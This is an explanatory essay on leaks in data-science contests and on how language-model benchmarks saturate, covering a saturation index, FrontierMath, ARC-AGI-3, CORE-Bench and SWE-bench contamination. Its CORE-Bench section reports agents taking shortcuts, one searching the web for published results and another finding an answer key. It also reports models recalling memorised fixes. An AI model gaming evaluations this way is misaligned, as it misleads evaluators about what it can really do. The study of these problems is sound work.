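When a prize depends on rank, a contestant who finds a leak gains most by using it secretly. Once everyone knows about the leak, contestants who ignore it fall behind unless the organiser intervenes. In the Santander contest, Muir's error without the leak was 1.306, which would have ranked well below the 469th entrant.

Entrants in a Zindi flood-prediction contest argued about a leak in February 2025. Four days before the contest closed, snow (2025) announced the leak in *What is Zindi's general policy regarding leak?* and published it a few hours later. The order of locations in the file revealed which ones had flooded. Snow supplied a short program that could improve any entry that had not already separated flooded from dry places, and one contestant reported that their penalty fell from 0.0024 to 0.0020.

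Snow first accused the leading teams of knowingly using the leak, then apologised after several denied it. Critics in the thread argued that a model could not have learned the pattern by accident, partly because the test file ran in the opposite order to the training file. Snow later found that most of the gain came from a step that entrants could defend. Each flood happened on exactly one of 730 days, so the daily probabilities for a flooded place should add up to one, although knowing which places had flooded depended on the leak.

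Snow wanted Zindi to allow entrants to use the leak, since it was too late to restart the contest, while others said that using it defeated the contest's purpose. Snow and at least one other entrant did not use it in their final submissions. Besides conscience, they may have been motivated by Zindi's review of the top ten entrants' code.

Organisers who cancel results affected by a leak also hurt honest entrants. In *But what about the data leak?*, a discussion on the competition site AIcrowd, an organiser proposed either supplying new data or giving the affected problem no weight. A contestant asked the organisers to remember the teams that had spent their time on real models. If the problem had been given no weight, those teams' work on it would no longer have counted, just like the scores gained from the leak.

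### Leaks that stayed secret

Sculley and colleagues argue that leaks come to light quickly when thousands of teams work on one problem. This fits the pond contest, where an entrant described the flaw within a day, but it depends on someone who finds a leak choosing to disclose it.

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, ran a contest with a $10,000 first prize for predicting how quickly animals would find homes. The winning team scored 0.912 out of 1. Vice's *Kaggle data science community rocked by pet adoption contest cheating scandal* reports that the team had obtained the test answers, probably by scraping them from a website. Nobody noticed until nine months after the contest closed, when Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth, found the cheating while volunteering to help put the winning solutions into use on PetFinder's site.

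Kaggle itself leaked private scores for even longer. In December 2020, users found that their browsers were receiving the private scores and ranks of their own entries before contests had ended. Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API* quotes Kaggle as saying that the bug might have been live since 18 November 2019, about 13 months earlier. The bug turned the private leaderboard into a second public one that a contestant could overfit, though it did not reveal the answers directly. Kaggle fixed it quickly, believed that one person had used it to gain an advantage, and expected most past results to stand.

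### Repairing a contest

A leak may remain after the organizers of a contest remove the clue that people noticed. In 2015 Dato, a software company, ran a Kaggle contest called Truly Native, in which entrants had to spot web pages with sponsored content. The dates on the archived files revealed many of the answers, apparently because Dato had collected sponsored and ordinary pages at different times. Guts's *Target Leakage in ML* uses the contest as an example of recovering answers through side channels or outside data. Removing the file dates would not have fixed the leak, because the pages themselves mentioned dates and current news, from which a model could work out when Dato had collected them.

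The entrants in Zindi's pond contest asked the organisers for a similar repair, which was to shuffle the test rows and rescore existing entries. But everyone had already downloaded the sorted file and could match its rows to the shuffled ones by their contents, so a reliable fix would need test cases that nobody had seen.

Kaggle increasingly asks contestants to submit a program, which it runs on hidden data. In *Stranded Credentials*, Yao (2026) counts 26 medal contests in 2016 that accepted uploaded predictions and none that ran code. By 2024, 3 accepted predictions and 24 ran code. Running the code on hidden data prevents contestants from studying the final test file or filling in answers by hand. Some leaks remain, because a program can exploit sorted rows as easily as a person can, and it can also contain memorised answers. A participant recalls in *Kaggle Talk 3/22/2017* (2017) that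 the organisers of an early code-only contest on financial data rescored all the entries to defeat programs with particular times and stocks written into them.

Yao's figures are an indirect test of whether code contests rank contestants better. Before AI tools became common, a medal from either format predicted a contestant's later results about equally well. This suggests that the change of format made little difference, although skill at finding leaks might also carry over from one contest to the next.

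Scoring entries on events that have not yet happened, as in the basketball contest, protects better against leaks. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest on protein functions that 1,625 teams entered before laboratories had determined the answers. G-Research let each team choose two models and tested them on three months of live market data. DRW's contestants, by contrast, could see the test inputs.

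In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) describe a contest run by Optiver, another trading firm, in which public leaderboard scores became almost perfect. Private scores, which were based on stock prices after the deadline, improved only gradually. The public leaderboard was no longer informative, but the prizes did not depend on it.

This approach makes organisers wait for the results, and the future may differ from the past for reasons that have nothing to do with skill. In M5, a contest to forecast Walmart's sales, many leading teams raised their forecasts by 2% to 5% because sales had grown every previous June. June 2016 did not follow the pattern, and Bönisch and Losaria report that some teams in the public top 100 fell a long way in the rankings.

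### AI assistance and Wintermute's leaderboard

Hiding the answers does not by itself show an organiser how much of an entry is the contestant's own work. Yet Kaggle's results remained fairly informative after AI assistants became common. Yao examined 444,698 entries by individual contestants, comparing those from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 with those from 2023 to 2025. In the later period, the status levels that Kaggle awards for medals explained about a fifth less of the variation in results. Medals won within the past year kept most of their predictive value, and older medals had predicted little even before ChatGPT.

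Wintermute, a cryptocurrency trading firm, ran a contest called the Alpha Challenge, which asked people to solve problems based on real incidents recorded on public blockchains. The firm used the leaderboard to find talent and hired some of the strongest performers. In *Why the arena closes* (2026), it announced that it would not hold a ranked contest that year.

Wintermute explained that by late 2025 language models could solve non-trivial challenges and could keep trying until an answer worked. The models might also have learned about the incidents during training. A high place on the leaderboard could therefore reflect a contestant's judgement, a model's memory or an automated search, and Wintermute could no longer tell which.

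Wintermute gave no figures, so it is hard to know how far the ranking had deteriorated. Its contest was more exposed than most of Kaggle's because it drew on past events that anyone could read about. New, unpublished problems would have stopped entrants from relying on memory but not on automated search, and Wintermute would have had to give up the real cases that the contest was meant to teach. It instead released new case studies for practice, with no deadline, prizes or ranking, and left the 2025 leaderboard as the last one.

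## How quickly language-model benchmarks saturate

Wintermute's ranking lost its meaning when too many entrants could get the answers by machine. Developers of language models have a related problem with benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks on which they compare models. Scores on a new benchmark usually start low and climb until the best models are bunched near the top. This is called *saturation*, and developers then need a harder test to tell which model is better.

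A benchmark may saturate quickly because models are quickly getting better at the skill it tests. If the benchmark is a sound test and every leading model scores close to 100%, the models may have acquired the skill. Even so, the benchmark is no longer useful for ranking them.

### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common saturation is. The researchers started with 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. They found two more by searching highly cited papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, clear scoring and an up-to-date leaderboard. Benchmarks from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five of them. The researchers then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps.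 The final 60 benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old.

Under their definition, a benchmark is saturated if the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but well short of that level, the benchmark has *stagnated*. Stagnation can end when somebody builds a better kind of model. In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles on which models clustered at low scores until developers changed how they built models.

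The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap. Let s₁ and s₅ be their scores, written as fractions, and let n be the number of test questions. Then

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the size of gap that chance alone might produce. The index S is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. The first formula uses √n where an ordinary standard error would use n, because the benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues did not want the largest to dominate the results.

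Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, so √n is 31.6. If the first- and fifth-ranked models score 95% and 93%, the standard error of the gap is 6.0 percentage points, R (the gap divided by its standard error) is about 0.34, and the saturation score S is about 0.89. If the fifth model scores 85% instead, the standard error is 7.4 points, R is 1.34, and S is about 0.16. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9, so saturation is high in the first case but not in the second.

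### What the 60 benchmarks showed

Akhtar and colleagues found that saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, and very high on 14 of those. They found little support for most of their six hypotheses about which kinds of benchmark saturate faster.

| Expected to saturate faster | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public test sets | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
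| English-only tests | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Higher rate, but the English tests were 16 months older on average |
| Tests written partly or wholly by machine | 60, by method of construction | Expert-written tests did better at similar ages; fully synthetic ones also did well but were recent |
| Multiple choice and other closed answers | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
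| Older and more popular tests | All 60 | Older tests somewhat more saturated; popularity added little once age was known |
| Tests built from templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |

Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, as did those curated by experts. The evidence for expert curation is weaker, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older as well as more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI among the expert-made tests that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, but models have since come close to the maximum score. The results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, lists five models that scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 89.2% and 95.0% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

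Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend is not statistically significant. The percentages imply that the older group had 22 benchmarks, so the difference amounts to two or three of them. Yet Akhtar and colleagues also write that age "strongly" predicts saturation.

Both statements can be true because they come from different calculations. The percentages compare old benchmarks with new ones without adjusting for other differences. The claim about prediction comes from a regression, which estimates the effect of age while holding test size, language, format and other properties constant. If older benchmarks tend to have more questions, for example, their size would lower the index while their age raised it, and the two effects would partly cancel out in the percentages.

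The regression is not strong evidence, though. The published plot shows 20 coefficients estimated from only 60 benchmarks. The regression accounts for about 88% of the variation in the index, but that figure measures its fit to the benchmarks used to build it, and a regression with so many terms can fit some variation by chance. Akhtar and colleagues say their analysis does not directly identify the cause. Developers may have tuned their models to older tests, or models may have had more time to improve at what those tests measure.

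The sample may also understate the effect of age, because it included only benchmarks with a current leaderboard. If people stop updating a benchmark's leaderboard once the benchmark is saturated, the study missed many old, saturated ones.

### Weak points in the measurement

The count of 29 depends heavily on using √n. The table below applies the formula to the earlier examples with three versions of the test size, all of which Akhtar and colleagues tried on their own data.

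| Test size used in the formula, for 1,000 questions | S for 95% and 93% | S for 95% and 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the actual number) | 0.03 | Almost 0 |
| 31.6 (the square root) | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 1 (test size ignored) | 0.996 | 0.94 |

The order of the benchmarks was fairly stable. Rankings based on the square root of the number of questions had a correlation of 0.92 with rankings based on the actual number, and 0.88 with rankings that ignored size. The bands were less stable. Akhtar and colleagues sort the index into five, from very low to very high, and switching to the actual number left only 11 of the 60 benchmarks in the same band. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 29 in the same band. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated. Using the actual number of questions would lower every benchmark's index, so the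 count could only stay the same or fall.

Even so, the ordinary standard error would not be the right choice for these bands. If five equally good models had scores that differed only by sampling error, the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 1.6 standard errors apart, which gives an S of about 0.07. The index would then indicate low saturation for a benchmark that could not separate the models. The square root prevents this by making the error larger, but the size of the increase has no particular statistical justification.

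The study was almost bound to find that large test sets help, because its formula for S partly builds in that benefit. For the same models, scoring 95% and 93%, S is 0.97 with 100 questions and 0.70 with 10,000. The advice to write longer tests is still sound, because more questions help an organiser detect small differences.

The result on private test sets rests on very few cases. Akhtar and colleagues count four private benchmarks in one version of the paper and eight in another, and reach the same conclusion in both. If two out of four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. With four out of eight, the range would still be 16% to 84%. The study is therefore compatible with a large benefit from hiding the answers, or with none. Hiding the answers is also meant to stop models from memorising them, and a private test can do that well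 and still saturate once models are good enough to pass it.

The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues estimate a benchmark's ceiling as the best score so far, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, whose organisers regularly update its questions, had an S of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, for an S of 0.92. By the written definition, Math-500 is saturated and LiveBench has stagnated, but the index is higher for LiveBench.

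Finally, each of the study's values describes a single moment. In its data, the top five models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, the top five scores range from 93.7% to 96.0%, so the gap between first and fifth has shrunk from 4.8 to 2.3 percentage points. Measuring directly how quickly benchmarks saturate requires following individual benchmarks over time.

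### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. When Epoch AI announced the tier in July 2025, the best model scored 6.25%, or three of 48 hidden problems, according to the Manifold prediction-market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

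| Version of the test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 48 hidden problems | o4-mini | 6.25% |
| | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| Revised, 41 hidden problems | Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The two halves of the table are not directly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of all its problems. It corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If a model could not have earned credit for any of those 19 as written, the highest possible score on the original Tier 4 would have been 60% to 65%. The true limit was probably higher, since some errors may not have affected the answer. Still, part of the jump from 38% came from repairing the test. Backlist's *FrontierMath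 v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's summary, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

If nobody had checked the problems, scores on the tier might have levelled off far below 100%, and it would have looked as though the models had reached their limits. Akhtar and colleagues mention a similar case in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

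Memorised answers probably do not explain the rise, at least up to the spring of 2026. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had memorised the answers, they should have done better on the 28, but they did worse. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The two groups of problems may differ in difficulty, so this does not rule out a small advantage from access.

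Mathematicians' use of AI also grew quickly in the same period. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged help from AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Some of that rise may come from a greater willingness to disclose AI use, but it is more consistent with a real gain in AI's mathematical ability than with a gain confined to one test.

OpenAI described Tier 4 as saturated, and GPT-6 Astra's top score of 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems, is close to the ceiling. But the five models in OpenAI's table range from 73.2% to 97.6%, which gives an index of only about 0.18, in the low band. The tier can still separate strong models from slightly weaker ones, though it does little to rank the best. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by four problems, which chance could explain, and a better model could solve only one more than Astra.

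That month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a harder test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must settle each problem with a computer-checked proof on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts outside the official run, with larger budgets.

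The index is also misleading when nearly all models fail. Scores of 3% and 0% on 68 problems produce an S of about 0.78, so the formula rates a test that almost no model can begin to solve as highly saturated, because models that all fail are hard to tell apart. This may have raised the saturation rate of the youngest benchmarks in the study, which would make the difference between new and old ones look smaller.

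### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, although the speed depends on how the test is run. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the benchmark in March 2026 as a set of small game-like environments with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it efficiently. People could solve all the environments, while leading models scored below 1%.

Models play through a *harness*, a program that sends them the state of the game and passes back their moves. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. An adapted harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, a feature available in ordinary commercial use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that two such changes tripled the company's scores.

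| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The first two scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra's two scores, from September 2026, are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last two rows are November results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month.

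Scores on the adapted harness rose from almost zero to the ceiling in less than six months, but on the standard harness the leading models were still at least 21 points below the ceiling after eight months, and nine points apart. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used a different harness for each model, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same mistake. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement between two successive models from one company.

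The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. With its reasoning setting at "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness, 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning on the standard one. The adapted run that reached 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 on the standard harness. The model probably did worse on the standard harness because it lost its reasoning between moves and had to keep working out the game again from its notes.

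According to OpenAI, ARC Prize chose a simple harness because it makes models' weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer. That choice has also kept the benchmark useful for longer. But a standard score partly measures how well a model performs after losing its reasoning, which may not happen when customers use the model.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index has risen more slowly and is still far from its maximum. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported scores of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

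The best score has gained 39 points in 13 months, whereas the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 gained 91 points in 14 months, partly because of the corrections. The Remote Labor Index also separates the leaders clearly, since the best of the three models succeeds about twice as often as each of the other two.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that designers of new reasoning benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and problems on which human experts still beat the models. FrontierMath Erdős lacks the last of these, since no expert had solved its problems either. The Remote Labor Index lacks easy grading, because someone has to compare each finished project with a professional's. Slow grading may give developers fewer chances to tune their models to the test. This could explain why the index's scores have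 risen more slowly, but three benchmarks are too few to show whether it does.

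## What a saturated benchmark still measures

Leading models that all score close to 100% may have mastered the task or only learned that particular test. Faulty questions can also hold scores down, as they did on FrontierMath. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by the score alone, so they have to read the records of how models reached their answers, write new questions of the same kind, and check the questions that models still get wrong.

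### CORE-Bench

*CORE-Bench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests how well AI agents can check scientific results. An agent gets the code and data behind a published paper, has to make the code run, and then answers questions about the output. The benchmark has 270 tasks, based on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. On the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets no instructions beyond the paper's README file, so it has to install the right software and work out what to run. In 2024, an agent that the benchmark's creators had built for it solved only 60% of the tasks on the easiest level.

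The researcher Nicholas Carlini later submitted an agent that scored close to the maximum on the 45 test tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, after a few grading errors were corrected by hand. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then investigated what such a score meant. They used language models to search the best agents' logs for suspicious steps, and read the flagged runs and all the failures themselves.

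They found faults in 31 of the 45 tasks. Fifteen contained errors. One question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the official answer was the lowest. Twenty tasks, including four of those fifteen, let an agent get the answer without reproducing the paper's results. In one, the agent had to name the blue line in a graph, and could guess the name because a common plotting program assigns colours in a fixed order. The errors mostly lowered scores and the shortcuts raised them, so the original accuracy figures could have been too high or too low.

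These faults would have been hard to find in 2024, because agents often failed to install compatible software and so rarely got far enough to take a shortcut or have a correct answer marked wrong.

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10, which left 39 in the new version, CORE-Bench v1.1. If shortcuts had produced the high scores, the scores should have fallen. Instead, the best agent solved all 39 tasks and several others solved 38.

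The agents might still have been tuned to the kinds of paper in the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues therefore tested 12 agents on 19 tasks, drawn mostly from fields the benchmark had not covered, such as physics and engineering. The agents averaged 91% on these tasks, compared with 94% on v1.1, a difference of less than one task in 19. The test is small, so even an agent that solved all 19 could have a true success rate as low as 83%. The researchers also dropped five tasks after studying the agents' failures, and checking mainly failures tends to raise scores. Still, large-scale tuning to the original fields would probably have caused a larger drop.

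The agents had full web access, so they could also try to look up the answers. In one run, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty, searched online for the paper's published results, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In a test on another benchmark, an agent found the actual answer key.

### What still separated the agents

Accuracy no longer distinguished the best agents on CORE-Bench, but it still varied widely with the *scaffold*, the program that lets a model run commands and read files. The figures below are for v1.1. The models' reasoning settings differed somewhat between scaffolds.

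| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

CORE-Agent, the scaffold from the original benchmark, produced both the best result and the worst. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so equal scores could hide different abilities. For every task, Opus 4.5 succeeded with at least one of its three scaffolds, and so did GPT-5.4. A leaderboard that lists only models would therefore attribute to them much that depends on the scaffold.

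Costs differed too. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on its high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran five agents five more times each and asked them how confident they were in their answers. The agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. No agent's confidence appeared to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. Agents reported lower confidence after many failed commands, although these failures did not predict wrong answers. A scientist using one of these agents would have known that about one answer in 14 was wrong, but could not have used the agent's confidence to identify it.

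CORE-Bench is meant to measure useful help with real research, so the researchers ran a small experiment on 20 papers from outside the benchmark. Five people made 50 attempts to reproduce a result, half of them with an agent. Attempts without an agent took 2.1 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 unassisted attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did all the work after setup.

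This is better evidence of usefulness than another point of accuracy would be, but the five participants co-wrote the study and knew when they had an agent. The experiment also measured time, not correctness, because nobody had independently established what the papers' code should produce.

### Fresh copies of old tests

Researchers can test directly for adaptation by building a new test the same way as the old one and comparing scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for two collections of labelled pictures that developers had used for almost ten years to compare image-recognition programs. For ImageNet, the larger collection, they took 10,000 new photographs from the same website and roughly the same period as the originals, and gave the labellers the original instructions.

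Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, and by 3 to 15 on the smaller collection, CIFAR-10. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, as these examples from ImageNet show:

| Model | Original test | New test | Rank, original | Rank, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
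| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones, which suggests that the drop did not come from developers overfitting to the old test. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after years of tuning on the same pictures. Across all the models, the new score was roughly 1.11 times the original score minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.11 points on the new one.

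Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the models' scores almost exactly matched the originals. The old scores had overstated how well the models would do on similar photographs, but they remained a good guide to which model was better. This agrees with the Kaggle study described above, which found little overfitting to public leaderboards.

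Another problem with language models is that developers train them on text from the internet, which may include the test questions and answers. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it can happen unintentionally.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested language models for overfitting to GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems from 2021. Their employer, Scale AI, paid people to write 1,205 similar problems without AI help and kept this set, GSM1k, private.

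Harder questions could explain a drop, as they had for ImageNet, so Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether the new problems were harder. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both sets.

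Some models, including most of the Phi and Mistral families, nevertheless did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Because the inflation was uneven this time, two models with the same GSM8k score could differ by several points on new problems, and the old ranking was unreliable for models with similar scores. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k.

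Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test tended to have larger drops in score on new problems. The rank correlation was about 0.6, which suggests that memorised questions explain only part of the inflation. Even the affected models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

Results on fresh data can be similarly mixed today. *AssayBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of biological screening experiments. Scores fell on LaTest, its set of fresh data. Gemini 3 Pro did better on often-cited experiments, which it was more likely to have seen in training. But leading language models still did best relative to other methods on the fresh data, so memory cannot be their only advantage.

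### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem reported and fixed in a public software project. The model is given the report and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and filtered out faulty ones.

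By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the task description did not mention, such as the name of a new function, so they rejected working fixes. Other tests checked for features that were not part of the task.

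That makes about 82 faulty tasks. If all of them were impossible, the highest attainable score would be about 84%. The best models were already within three points of that, so the faulty tasks could have caused much of the apparent slowdown.

Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which release had introduced it. Faulty tasks can therefore help detect contamination, since a model that passes one has either guessed an arbitrary detail or remembered it.

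OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI published examples but no overall rate. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports rates from an experiment that gave models a task's identification number and a few facts about the problem, but none of the code. Every model tested showed signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall parts of the actual fix or the tests for more than 18%. The 18% figure is safer because the 65% figure also includes tasks where a model only named the right file, which a model that knows the software well might guess.

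Models also differ in how much existing code they reproduce. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents write 186 whole programs from a specification and measured what share of the 12-token sequences in each agent's code also appeared in the public original. The share was above half on between 24 and 30 tasks each for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and on no tasks for eight other models. If recalled code helps an agent pass, comparisons between these models will partly reflect memorization.

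### The replacement fails too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where signs of contamination were rarer and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation less than five months after making it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

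Models could score 80% on a benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken partly because some tests were too lenient, so an incomplete fix could pass. Reviewers judged 34.1% of tasks broken and gave lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. That leaves about 25% with another main fault, usually a requirement that the model could not reasonably infer. If models had failed all of those, the best possible score would have been about 75%, so they must have met some of the hidden requirements by luck, memory or a good sense of how programmers write code. A high score therefore reflects these as well as programming skill.

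Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of audits and leakage checks, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. The CORE-Bench researchers did much of this when they published v1.1 with a list of the faults they had fixed.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that keeping the test questions private deals with only one. For instance, some contamination arises during a particular run, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released. The classification needs work, since two outsiders who applied it to published documents often disagreed.

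Old public tests may still be useful for comparing methods. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) recommends fixed benchmarks for this purpose and regularly refreshed ones for judging the newest models. Comparing methods on a fixed benchmark makes sense if they use the same model, because whatever the model has memorized is then available to all of them.

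### Right once and right every time

A benchmark with few faults and little contamination can still hide differences between models if it reports only average accuracy. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) used revised versions of older tests to find the hardest one on which a model makes no mistakes. Six of the revised tests covered mathematics, from single calculations to high-school problems. The difference between 98% and 100% matters most on a test used this way.

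*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to current models. The benchmark, which Google released in November, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and measured how often each was right on a single try and how often it was right consistently, across repeated tries and variants.

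The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged only 86% for consistency. Some of that drop is expected by chance, since a model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But the consistency scores also separate the leaders again, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent model.

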